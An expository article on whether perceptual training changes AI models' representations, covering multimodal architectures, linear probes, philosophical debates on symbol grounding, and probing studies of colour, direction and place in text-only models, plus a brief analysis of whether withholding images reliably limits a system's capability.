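# Perceptual grounding in AI models: its effect on representations, and whether restricting inputs limits capability

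## Text-only and multimodal models, and three ways to restrict inputs

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Some of these models, such as the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, are text-only, meaning that they are trained only on text and accept only text as input. Others are multimodal and also accept images, audio or video. Each type of data a model accepts is called an input modality. The most common multimodal models are vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text. OpenAI's GPT-4o can work this way.

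The difference raises two questions. The first is whether training on perceptual data changes how a model represents the world, that is, whether it gives the model perceptual grounding, a link between its internal states and the world that comes from sensory data. (An older version in philosophy is the symbol grounding problem, the problem of how symbols can mean anything if only other symbols define them.) The second, more practical question is whether keeping perceptual inputs away from a system limits what it can do, and does so reliably enough to serve as a safety boundary.

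Most of what follows uses one example. A user has a photograph of a kitchen where a kettle sits on a gas stove, one burner is lit, and a tea towel hangs close to the flame. The user asks a model, "Is anything here dangerous?"

### From words and pixels to one sequence of vectors

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, builds that vocabulary by repeatedly merging strings of characters that often occur together. The user's question might become five tokens: "Is", "anything", "here", "dangerous" and "?". The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers learned in training. A transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of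 which updates every vector with information from the others. It then turns the last vector into a probability for every token that could come next.

Training rewards good probabilities. For a text of tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, write the standard loss as

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}).$$

If a text-only model gives "stove" a probability of 0.5 after "The kettle is on the", that token adds 0.69 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) to the loss. At a probability of 0.05, it adds 3.0. Training changes the network's weights to reduce the total loss over trillions of tokens. The loss depends only on the probabilities the model gives to the tokens in the text, so whatever the model contains about kitchens got there because it improved those predictions.

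Images enter the model in a similar way. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) showed in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* that a nearly unmodified transformer can classify images if it receives them as a sequence. They cut an image of height H and width W into square patches P pixels wide, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. A 224 × 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned matrix maps to a vector called the patch embedding. A second learned vector, the position embedding, marks the patch's place in the sequence. The position embeddings initially contain no information about two-dimensional layout, so the network has to learn from data that patch 15 lies directly beneath patch 1.

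A vision-language model puts such vectors in the same sequence as the text embeddings. In Google's Gemma 3, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), a separate image encoder of about 417 million parameters divides an 896 × 896 image into 4,096 patches and computes a vector for each. Averaging neighbouring vectors reduces these to 256, and a linear projection converts them to the vector width the language model uses. The kitchen photograph becomes 256 vectors, which join the question's five vectors in the sequence. Each image vector corresponds roughly to a square of 56 × 56 pixels, so a small flame may share a vector with the pan above it.

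In many of these systems, the loss still counts only text tokens, as Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *More Than Seeing*. The model therefore benefits from an image only when it helps predict the accompanying words, which are often predictable without it. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) measured this in models that take in image patches without a separate encoder. On pictures of text, the loss fell by 0.83 nats between 1 billion and 40 billion training tokens, yet replacing the picture with a uniform one never raised the loss by more than 0.11 nats. Nearly all the improvement came from better language modeling, which shows that a model can train on millions of images and still depend on them very little.

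### Late fusion and native multimodal pretraining

Developers combine the two kinds of data in two main ways, which differ in when the images arrive.

Late fusion starts from a finished language model:

1. The developer trains a language model on text alone.
2. The developer takes an image encoder that someone has trained separately, often by matching pictures to their captions.
3. A small projection layer, or adapter, joins the encoder's output to the language model's input.
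4. Training continues on images paired with text.

Developers differ in which parts they train in the last step. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which the encoder and the language model stay frozen and only the thin projector is trained, to turn photographs into vectors that the language model can already use. The language model therefore learned everything it contains about kitchens before it received any photographs. Other developers also train the language model's weights, so the images can change what it learned from text.

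Native multimodal pretraining trains one network from random weights, on a mix of text and image-text documents from the first step. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models this way at six sizes, up to 3 billion active parameters, on 250 billion tokens of text and up to 75 billion tokens of multimodal data. The models took in images as 32 × 32 patches through a single embedding layer. They argue for this design on the grounds that late fusion joins two sets of representations that were learned separately, on different data and under different objectives.

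Researchers have a further reason to train from scratch. If a late-fusion model answers well about the tea towel and the flame, it may have learned that cloth burns from text, before it was trained on any pictures. Tong and colleagues point out that what a pretrained language model already knows confounds any conclusion about what multimodal training taught it. Their own default set-up is not entirely from scratch, though, because it takes its image vectors from a frozen encoder that had already learned from captioned pictures.

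Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, directly compared mixing images in from the start with adding them late, in models of 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters. With the same total data, mixing them in from the start gave a lower loss on text, while adding them late gave a lower loss on image captions. The late-fusion advantage on captions shrank roughly with the square root of model size, so a model four times as large kept about half of it. Late fusion's disadvantage on text did not shrink. They also estimated that a token of plain text helps with captions only about 0.013 times as much as a caption token does. The style of the text probably accounts for a good part of this gap, since web captions are an odd, clipped kind of writing. For ordinary documents with pictures in them, a plain-text token helped at least as much as a token from those documents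 (1.34 times as much).

Researchers use the names for these designs inconsistently. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) uses "early fusion" for systems with separate pretrained encoders, and lists Qwen models as "native". *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) classifies Qwen3-VL as late fusion and Kimi K2.5 as early fusion, but *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* cites Kimi K2.5 as an example of late fusion. A model's label is therefore weak evidence of how it was trained.

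### Representations and linear probes

As a model processes the word "kettle", each layer updates the vector for that token. The vector at a given layer is the model's representation of the token in that context. It consists of thousands of unlabelled numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them whether they encode the fact that kettles get hot.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed a simple instrument for this. The researcher runs many inputs through the model, records the vectors at one layer, and trains a small separate predictor to recover some known property from them. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a linear probe is

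$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the representation at layer ℓ, $W$ and $b$ are the probe's own learned parameters, and $g$ converts the result into a prediction. For a number, such as a temperature, $g$ usually leaves the result as it is; for a category it produces probabilities. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers.

Suppose a layer represents words in two dimensions, with "kettle" at (2, 1), "oven" at (3, 0), "fridge" at (0, 2) and "ice tray" at (1, 3), and we want a probe to predict whether each thing gets hot in use. A probe with $W = (1, -1)$ and $b = 0$ subtracts the second number from the first. The scores are 1, 3, −2 and −2, so treating scores above zero as "hot" classifies all four correctly. The real test is a word the probe was not trained on. If "toaster" is at (4, 2), it scores 2, which is also correct.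 In a text-only model, that would be evidence that text had been enough to arrange appliances by heat.

A failed linear probe doesn't show that a representation lacks the information being tested for. For example, if a representation places two hot things at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and two cold things at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), no straight line separates hot from cold, so every linear probe fails. Yet multiplying the two coordinates gives 1 for the hot things and −1 for the cold ones. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes the general point that information can be present in a representation without being linearly decodable.

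A probe's success can also mislead, because some of what it finds may come from the input and the probe itself rather than from what the model learned. Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained image classifier and found that its random layers alone cut the error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. One check is to retrain the probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract that accuracy from its accuracy on the true labels. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting this difference, known as selectivity. A probe that scores 90% on heat and 85% on random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points, which is weak evidence that the model learned to represent heat.

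They also stress that a model may never use what a probe can decode. To test whether it does, a researcher can delete the probe's direction from the representation and check whether the model's behaviour changes. In the kitchen example, this moves "kettle" from (2, 1) to (1.5, 1.5), where the heat score is zero. If the model's answers about burns then get worse, it was probably relying on that direction, provided the deletion did not damage something else. If they stay the same, the model may not have used the direction, or it may hold the same information elsewhere.

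### Three restrictions

Suppose a developer does not want a system to find out what is in the kitchen photograph. The developer could withhold any of three things, which people often confuse.

A training-time restriction excludes perceptual data from training. DeepSeek-R1 was trained without images and cannot take the photograph as input, though its training text may still include recipes, fire-safety leaflets and descriptions of many kitchens. Such restrictions vary in degree. In *More Than Seeing*, Wu and colleagues replaced every image vector with the same blank padding vector but kept the captions, so their restricted models still learned from what people had written about the images.

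With a run-time restriction, the developer withholds images from a model in use, regardless of what it was trained on. For example, GPT-4o might receive a prompt without the accompanying image. Its weights still reflect its training on images, and whoever controls the interface can lift the restriction immediately.

The remaining option is to deny the system tools that turn images into text. This restriction is easy to overlook because a description of a photograph reaches the model as ordinary text. *Latent-Lens* (2026) includes a prompt that gives a text-only model a vision model's response to an image, identifies it as such, and requests an answer based on it. If the description mentions a towel beside a lit burner, the text-only model can recognize the fire hazard without receiving the image.

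*Be My Eyes* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested all of these conditions on the same exam questions. It paired a text-only reasoner with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model that receives the image and the question. The reasoner queries the small model for details over at most five turns, and the small model then gives the final answer. The scores below are percentages correct on MMMU Pro, a set of college-level questions about images.

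| System | Images in training | Image given directly | Describer available | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | yes | no | 56.7 |
| GPT-4o, text-only use | yes | no | no | 29.4 |
| GPT-4o, text-only use | yes | no | yes | 49.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | no | no | no | 36.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | no | no | yes | 57.2 |

GPT-4o scored 27.3 points lower without the image, and adding the describer recovered 20.5 of those points. With the describer, R1 scored slightly higher than GPT-4o did with direct access to the images. The small describer model scored only 39.8 on its own, so the result came from the combination. These models are old now and their absolute scores matter little, but the pattern suggests that "text-only" doesn't reliably describe what a system can do.

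R1's lead without pictures doesn't show what image training does, because R1 and GPT-4o differ in far more than their exposure to images. The comparison also used exam questions about charts and diagrams, which suit verbal description better than a task like guiding a hand towards a hot pan would. When Huang and colleagues built training data for the describer, they discarded questions that were not answered correctly in any sampled conversation, and they attributed those failures mostly to visual content too complex or abstract to convey in text.

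### Why one answer does not settle the other

Even if researchers established that image training thoroughly reshapes a model's representations, and that text-only models represent kitchens sparsely and inaccurately, this would not show that a text-only system is safely limited. R1 scored 57.2, matching a model with image training, because an inexpensive describer supplied enough information about each image. Many other tasks, such as writing software, may need no image.

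Even if training on text alone produced the same representations as training on text and images, withholding images could still limit a model. General knowledge of kitchens does not include which burner is lit in a particular kitchen. GPT-4o lost nearly half its score when it was tested without the images, although its weights were the same. How much such a restriction limits a system depends on whether the task requires particular facts that only the image contains, and on whether anything else the system can access can put those facts into words.

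## Arguments about what text alone can teach

Decades before language models could pass exams, philosophers were asking whether a machine that receives only symbols could mean anything by them. The debate mixes a question about meaning with one about performance. The first is whether the word "kettle" inside a text-only model is about kettles. The second is whether the model will make mistakes that perceptual training would have prevented. Only the second bears directly on whether restricting inputs limits a system.

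### From form to meaning

The classic argument is from *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, in which the psychologist Harnad (1990) imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. A person who already speaks another language might just manage it. Cryptologists have done something similar with ancient scripts by drawing on a first language and on experience of the world. Harnad thinks the task is impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language, because every definition leads only to more characters and never to the things they refer to.

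Harnad's argument is about symbol systems, machines that combine tokens by explicit rules that depend only on the tokens' arbitrary shapes. Such a machine would run identically whatever the tokens meant, so Harnad concludes that any meaning must come from the people who interpret the machine, as it does with the words in a book.

He proposed to build meaning up from the senses instead. *Iconic* representations are internal copies of what reaches the sense organs, which let a system tell two kettles apart. *Categorical* representations keep only the features that separate kettles from jugs and pans, so the system can name a kettle. Words attach to these categories, and sentences can then define new words. Someone who can pick out pots and spouts can learn from words alone that a kettle is a pot with a spout.

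In 1990, Harnad did not count neural networks as symbol systems, and he suggested them as the mechanism that might learn the categories. He also held that a sensory copy, like the image in a camera, means nothing by itself, so on his account a camera alone would not solve the problem.

Harnad later applied the argument to language models in *Vector Grounding?* (2023), which treats a model's vectors as one more kind of symbol. He grants that most words can get their meaning through other words, and reports that about 1,000 grounded words are enough to define the rest of a dictionary. But he argues that those 1,000 need a direct link to the things they name, by which he means the ability to recognise and handle those things. He would look for that ability in a robot that could pass for a person over a lifetime. A vision-language model that only receives photographs would meet this standard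 partially at best.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, aimed a related argument at language models specifically. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. A language model learns only from form, the observable marks of language.
2. Meaning is the relation between those marks and what speakers intend to communicate with them.
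3. Nobody can learn that relation from the marks alone.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning.

A thought experiment supports the third premise. Two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the signals, and eventually answers in place of one of the castaways. It has never encountered a coconut or a tree. Bender and Koller hold that the octopus means nothing by its replies, however sensible they look to the castaway who reads them.

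Bender and Koller (2020) also predicted that the octopus would give itself away when faced with some questions, such as a castaway asking about building a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) object in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models often answer such questions plausibly. This rebuttal is weaker than it looks, because the octopus only overheard two people chatting, whereas a language model has probably read about levers, rope and siege engines. It does show that "text alone" can mean very different amounts of information, and that a system that fails with a little text may succeed with much more.

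The third premise is the most vulnerable part of the argument. Someone who has only one side of a relation can still learn about the other side if the first bears traces of it. Coelho Mollo and Millière give examples from grammar. People tend to narrate events in the order they happened, and to put words together when the things they stand for belong together. How often "caught fire" follows "left the towel by the burner" also depends partly on how towels burn. How much a learner could recover from such traces is partly a mathematical question.

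### What a perfect learner could recover from code

In a second thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagined a system that reads a great deal of code but never sees a program run. They doubted that it could learn what the code does. One reply was that programmers write tests into their code. With a line such as `x = 3; assert x == 3`, a programmer claims that two expressions have the same value, and such claims are usually true. A system that read enough of them might learn how the language works.

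Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, turned this exchange into a theorem. They give the learner an *assertion oracle*, a device that correctly answers any question of the form "do these two expressions have the same value here?" Write $[\![e \mid \kappa]\!]$ for the value of expression $e$ in context $\kappa$, where the context is the text on either side of it. The oracle is then

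$$\aleph(e, e' \mid \kappa) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } [\![e \mid \kappa]\!] = [\![e' \mid \kappa]\!] \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This setup is far more favorable than real training, in which a model learns only from what people happened to write. According to this argument, if even this learner fails, a language model must fail too.

Success means *emulation*, which involves two programs. The first receives an expression without its context, can query the oracle a finite number of times, and outputs a representation. The second receives two representations and a context, and must determine without the oracle whether the two expressions have the same value in that context. The pair succeeds if its answers are correct for every language in a given class, in every context.

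The result depends on a property called *strong transparency*. A language is strongly transparent if each expression has the same value wherever it can validly occur. Simple arithmetic is strongly transparent, since 2+6 is 8 in any sum. Python is not, because the variable `x` can be 3 in one program and 50 in another.

Merrill and colleagues prove that emulation is always possible for strongly transparent languages. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and asks the oracle whether each has the same value as its expression. It stops at the first match and outputs that string's position in the list. For example, if the alphabet is the ten digits and the plus sign, and the empty string is at position 0, then 2+6 and 5+3 both first match the string "8", so both receive the number 9. The search always ends because the list includes the expression itself.

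The learner in this proof ends up with a correct system of labels for expressions that have the same value, but it never learns what eight is. Harnad could accept the theorem and point out that the labels refer to nothing. Merrill and colleagues concede that a system without grounding cannot identify objects in the world, and they ask whether it can act as though it could.

Without strong transparency, a learner sometimes can't determine what expressions mean from text alone. One counterexample is a family of nearly identical languages that differ only in the value of a hidden constant, M, which may be any whole number or infinity. Each program contains a written number n and a function, `leq()`, that returns whether n < M. The learner has to work out when `leq()` has the same value as `True`.

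Suppose the learner asks about n = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and the oracle answers "same" every time. These answers fit both an infinite M and M = 1,001, so the learner produces the same representations in both cases. But at n = 1,001 the function returns true if M is infinite and false if M is 1,001, so the second program must be wrong in one of the two cases. More questions don't help, because after any finite number of them M could still be one more than the largest n tried.

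The proof is sound, but it has little bearing on language models because emulation requires zero errors across infinitely many contexts. Merrill and colleagues note that if n has an upper limit, the learner can find what it needs by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for a limit of a million. The difficulty also isn't specific to text. Someone who watched these programs run on a screen would still see a finite number of outputs, which would fit two values of M equally well. The learner lacks the value of M, which a line of documentation could supply to a reader who already understood that line.

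Real language also differs from this setting because an expression's value in the model depends only on the surrounding text, whereas what "that burner" refers to depends on the kitchen. Merrill and colleagues expect such words to make learning harder and think a similar result likely holds for natural language, but they say they have not proved one. They also leave open what happens when a learner has several oracles, which is how they would model a system with images.

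### Reference through other people

Several philosophers and cognitive scientists reject the idea that a text-only system must lack meaning, for different reasons.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that meaning does not depend on reference. The word "unicorn", for example, has a meaning although there are no unicorns. On their view, a concept's meaning is largely its *conceptual role*, its relations to other concepts. An internal state means "kettle" because of how it connects to boiling, water, lids and scalds. If so, determining whether a model has meanings requires examining how its internal states relate to one another, and the fact that it was trained on form does not imply that it has none.

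Conceptual role seems to be enough for words such as "and" and "or". For "kettle" it faces an old difficulty, which Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise. Many different networks of concepts are equally coherent, so something else has to determine which of them fits this world. For example, a learner could know that the heart is on the left, that left is opposite right and that most people write with their right hand, and still be unable to tell which side of the kitchen "left" refers to.

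Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that meaning requires reference and argue that text-only models can have it. They first distinguish five things that researchers call grounding.

| Kind of grounding | What it links a representation to | Example for "kettle" |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | The thing itself | Actual kettles |
| Sensorimotor | Sensory and motor representations in the same system | The look of steam, the movement of pouring |
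| Relational | Other words or concepts | "boil", "lid", "teapot" |
| Communicative | What another speaker understands | Two cooks agreeing which kettle they mean |
| Epistemic | Stored information | A database entry about kettles |

They argue that only referential grounding answers Harnad's problem. Harnad's own solution would link a word such as "kettle" to an internal image of a kettle, but they object that this connects one vector to another and doesn't explain what makes either of them about kettles.

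Coelho Mollo and Millière borrow two conditions for a vector to refer to something from teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what a mental state is about by its function. First, the state must carry information about the thing through some chain of causes. Smoke carries information about fire in this way, but it doesn't represent fire and cannot misrepresent it. So the second condition is that evolution, learning or training must have kept the state because it carried that information. This history gives the state a function, and it can misrepresent the thing by failing to perform that function.

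They think text can satisfy the first condition because people wrote it in response to the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because a chain of testimony connects them to someone who has. A language model would be one more link in that chain. For the second condition, they point to fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Human raters rank the model's answers, partly for truthfulness, and training strengthens the internal states that produced the preferred answers. On this theory, a state that survives because it led to true statements about boiling water has acquired the function of tracking facts about boiling water.

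*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the published version, keeps the conclusion that a language model can meet both conditions without images or a body. In a post introducing it, Coelho Mollo and Millière add, more tentatively, that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough. Their example is a model that predicts legal moves in a board game and tracks the board because this improves its predictions.

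They also argue that perceptual training would not be *sufficient*, using their own thought experiment. In it, brain implants record everything that millions of people perceive and do from birth, and a model learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. Its word for "kettle" would have as much sensorimotor grounding as anyone could require. But the model would still be predicting the next item in a sequence produced by people's contact with the world, as a language model does. They see more promise in recent robot models, whose training ties perception to whether an action succeeded.

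Harnad replies that not every word can be learned from testimony alone. A blind person can learn about colour from what others say, but only because that person's own experience already grounds enough other words. Part of this dispute is about what "grounding" means. Harnad uses it to mean an ability to recognise and handle things, which a text-only model plainly lacks. Coelho Mollo and Millière use it to mean a causal and training history, which a model could have without that ability.

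Their second condition has drawn more damaging criticism. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that a model before fine-tuning represents only which words occur together, and that fine-tuning directs its states towards what people *believe*. If raters wrongly thought that water puts out burning oil, training would reward the false answer, and the surviving state would track the raters' opinion about oil fires. This is a serious objection to the argument from human ratings, but it has less force where the reward depends on facts about the world, such as whether a program runs or crashes. The paper also argues that a system can understand the world without having states directed at it, so its conclusion does not support the expectation that text-only models will be incompetent.

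Cojocariu (2026) similarly argues in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* that language models get their connection to the world from human raters. He infers that no test conducted in language can distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently good command of language.

Looking inside the model doesn't settle the matter either. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, revive a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. An internal state might become active whenever a dog is present, and also when a horse appears in bad light. Correlations can't determine whether it represents dogs and is sometimes wrong, or represents "dog, or horse in bad light" and is never wrong. Landau and Keren raise this problem against the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that large models are converging on a shared picture of reality, but it applies equally to a linear probe. What the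 vector for "kettle" represents depends partly on how the rest of the model uses it, which a probe alone doesn't reveal.

### Whether thought needs senses, and how much text carries

Text-only models might still think even if their words never refer to objects such as kettles. Chalmers (2023), a philosopher of mind, argues in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* that it does not. He argues that there could be a *pure thinker*, a being that has never had senses but can still reason, for instance about mathematics. If such a being is possible, a model's lack of senses does not show that it does not think or understand.

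The conclusion rules out one argument that language models don't think, but it doesn't show that any of them do. It is most convincing for abstract subjects, because a being that can prove theorems without senses might still have no thoughts about the smell of gas.

In *AI and the Limits of Language*, Browning and LeCun (2022) focus on how much knowledge language can convey and mostly set aside questions of principle. (LeCun is one of the founders of deep learning and a persistent critic of the idea that language models will reach human-level intelligence.) They argue that language conveys limited information because speakers compress what they know and leave out whatever listeners can fill in from experience. Much knowledge is also never put into words and exists in images, maps and practised skills. They conclude that a system that learns from text alone gets a shallow version of what people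 know, and that more text will not take it to human-like intelligence.

Comparing byte counts greatly overstates what the text-only system is missing. An 896 × 896 photograph of the kitchen holds about 2.4 million colour values, while "A tea towel hangs beside a lit burner" has 37 characters. But the sentence contains what the user needed, and most of the colour values describe the worktop.

The point about compression is stronger, at least for a single text. A forum post, *LLMs are stuck in Plato's cave*, illustrates it with Wikipedia's description of an elephant, which mentions the trunk, tusks, ear flaps and pillar-like legs. Its author generated a picture of a deliberately odd animal that fits the description. But a language model reads thousands of passages about elephants, including complaints about damaged fences, and each rules out some of the odd animals. The post's author accepts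 this, and claims only that learning the world from text takes far more computation than learning it from images.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also think text carries less information about the world than sensory recordings do, and they see this as a difference of degree. Their position seems the most defensible.

### What experiments could check

Some of these positions are hard to test by experiment. No test is needed to show that a text-only model fails Harnad's requirement, because it cannot handle physical objects. Chalmers claims only that a thinker without senses is possible, so a text-only model that reasons badly is not evidence against him. If Cojocariu is right, a score on a text task can show what a model is able to do but not whether its words refer to anything.

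Bender and Koller's prediction that text-only models will eventually fail is easier to test, as long as the questions involve physical situations nobody has written about. A researcher might describe an unlikely pile of pans and ask which one falls first if someone pulls out the lid at the bottom. If the prediction is right, text-only models should do much worse on such questions than on familiar ones. If a lack of perception causes this drop, it should be smaller in otherwise similar models that also trained on images or video.

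The theorem can't be tested directly, because no experiment can cover every context. Researchers could test it loosely by training a model on code without its output, then comparing the model's accuracy on expressions with a constant value and on variables whose value changes. If Merrill and colleagues have found a real weakness, the model should make more errors on the variables. Comparing it with models also trained on the programs' outputs would show how much of that weakness comes from the missing grounding.

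Piantadosi and Hill's account predicts that the internal states of a capable text-only model are related to each other much as human concepts are. For example, the state for "simmer" should lie between those for "warm" and "boil". If a model answered cooking questions well without its states being arranged this way, the account could no longer explain its success.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument requires a model to have internal states that carry information about the world and affect its answers, and that training has kept because they do both. An arrangement of states alone is not enough. A researcher could look for such states before and after fine-tuning, and delete them to see whether factual accuracy falls. To test the rival view, that fine-tuning trains models to match what people believe, the researcher could have raters reward a mistake they share about oil fires, then check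 whether the state behind the model's answer matches the raters' belief or the rest of the evidence in its training text.

Browning and LeCun's position and the forum post's imply different trends in the gap between text-only models and models with perceptual training. If text is merely an inefficient way to learn about the world, the gap should keep shrinking as the text-only models receive more data and computation. If text leaves out something essential, the gap should level off above zero and be widest for things people rarely put into words, such as how far a full pan can tilt before it spills.

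## Probing text-only models for colour, space and other perceptual structure

If the meaning of a word lies mostly in its relations to other words, as Piantadosi and Hill argue, a model trained only on text might arrange "red", "orange" and "blue" much as a sighted person does. Colour is a convenient test because there are good measurements of how different two colours look to people. Researchers have since looked for similar structure in directions, places and dates.

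### Colour words

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared the two arrangements of colour directly. The human arrangement came from a survey in which 51 speakers of American English each named 330 colour chips with single words. Every chip has a position in CIELAB, a colour space whose three axes run from dark to light, green to red and blue to yellow. Distance in this space roughly matches how different two colours look. The study kept the 18 most common colour terms and placed each at the average position of the chips people gave that name, so "red" is a single point.

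The models tested were BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which were standard text-only models at the time. In the most controlled version, the researchers put each colour term into 366 short sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and averaged the vectors the model computed for that term.

A BERT vector has about a thousand dimensions and CIELAB has three, so the positions can't be compared directly. The order of the similarities can. Suppose that in CIELAB the colour nearest to red is orange, then purple, then blue, while a model puts orange nearest, then blue, then purple. That gives three comparisons. The two rankings agree that orange is nearer than purple and that orange is nearer than blue, and they disagree about purple and blue. Kendall's τ, the score the study used, is (ignoring ties)

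$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D},$$

where $C$ counts the agreements and $D$ the disagreements. Here it is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated rankings score about 0. As a check, the researchers shuffled the colour positions among the words, and no model's score then differed significantly from zero.

Compared with the true positions, BERT's best layer scored 0.24, meaning about 62% of comparisons agreed, against 50% by chance. Smaller versions of BERT scored lower, down to 0.08 for the smallest. fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, scored 0.23, and the best of three simple counts of which words occur together scored 0.17. So the structure is real but weak, and most of it can be found without a language model. BERT put "violet" near "purple", "lavender" and "pink", as people do, but the order within such clusters did not match consistently.

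A second test gave much higher numbers. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict each chip's CIELAB position from a vector for the chip. The probe's selectivity (share of variance explained, measured against shuffled positions) reached 0.78 for the best language model and 0.70 to 0.72 for the word counts and fastText.

This test is easier than it looks, because a chip's vector is a weighted average of the vectors for the words people used to name it. By the time the probe is tested on a held-out green chip, it has trained on many other chips called "green" and can learn from them where green lies. It could probably do the same if each word had an arbitrary vector. Shuffling doesn't expose this problem, because it also breaks the link between chips and their names. The ranking test is therefore better evidence, despite its lower scores.

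Abdou and colleagues also found that colour words matched human perception less well if they often appear in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", and better if they describe many different kinds of thing. Plain statements such as "the banana is yellow" made no detectable difference, though 18 words is a small sample for this kind of analysis. In a preliminary test, VisualBERT and VideoBERT, two early models with visual training, gave much the same results as the text-only models.

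### Directions and colours from a few examples

A network of concepts alone cannot determine which side of a kitchen "left" refers to. *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (Patel and Pavlick, 2022) tested whether a few examples could teach a language model what such a word refers to, and whether the model would then get related words right without being shown them. It used four GPT-2 models and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

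For directions, the prompt contained small grids of zeros with a single 1, each labelled with the position of the 1, such as "northeast" for the top right corner. The prompt might give examples of north, east and northeast, and the model then had to label grids showing south, west and southwest. For colours, the prompt paired red-green-blue codes with names. It always included six basic colours, plus 57 more from one region of the colour space, and the test colours came from outside that region.

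GPT-3 might have memorised such pairs from web pages. To control for this, Patel and Pavlick rotated the worlds, so that "north" might mean right and "east" down. Rotation preserves every relation between the words but makes memorised answers wrong. They also scrambled the labels at random, which destroys the relations. The table gives the percentage of GPT-3's first answers that were correct.

| Test | True world | Rotated | Scrambled |
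|---|---|---|---|
| Directions, one side held out | 30 | 29 | 8 |
| Colours, other regions held out | 23 | 21 | 11 |
| Colours, held out at random | 42 | 41 | 14 |

Rotation barely lowered GPT-3's accuracy, while scrambling lowered it a lot, so GPT-3 was using relations between the words, though not reliably. GPT-2 models scored close to the 13% expected from guessing among the eight directions, and even GPT-3 failed to produce "northeast" when given examples of only the four basic directions (12%).

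The colour scores call for more caution. An answer counted as correct if it matched part of the name, so "blue" was accepted for "navy blue", and "blue" was one of six colours always in the prompt. A model could therefore score equally well in a rotated world by naming the nearest colour in the prompt. When Patel and Pavlick required the full name, the score for randomly held-out colours fell from 42% to 19%. The direction scores are cleaner evidence because the prompt never contained the answer.

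### Places and dates in Llama 2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a map of the world from Llama 2, a family of text-only models from Meta. They ran the names of 39,585 places through the model, recorded the vector at the last token of each name, and trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from it. They did the same for places in the United States and New York City, and also trained probes to predict the dates of historical figures, artworks and news headlines.

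They scored the probes on names left out of training, using

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error of the probe}}{\text{squared error of always guessing the average}}.$$

A probe scores 1 if its predictions are perfect and about 0 if it has learned nothing useful. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the probe scored 0.911 for places around the world, 0.864 for places in the United States and 0.359 for places in New York City. The scores for dates ranged from 0.746 for headlines to 0.885 for songs, books and films. More flexible, nonlinear probes did little better, and sometimes worse.

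A high probe score doesn't prove that the model contains a map. Suppose the model's vectors only encode which country a place is in. A probe could learn from its own training data to assign France the coordinates 46° north and 2° east, and would then put every French town in the middle of France. The resulting world map would look good, but the coordinates would come from the probe's training data rather than from the model.

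Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training data. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was, so random predictions would average 0.5. For the 70-billion-parameter model, leaving a country out raised the average error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe tended to put an unseen country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong absolute position. That counts against the probe relying only on which country a place is in, although information about larger regions could produce a similar result. In New York, leaving out a borough raised the error from 0.262 to 0.433, not far from the 0.5 expected from guessing.

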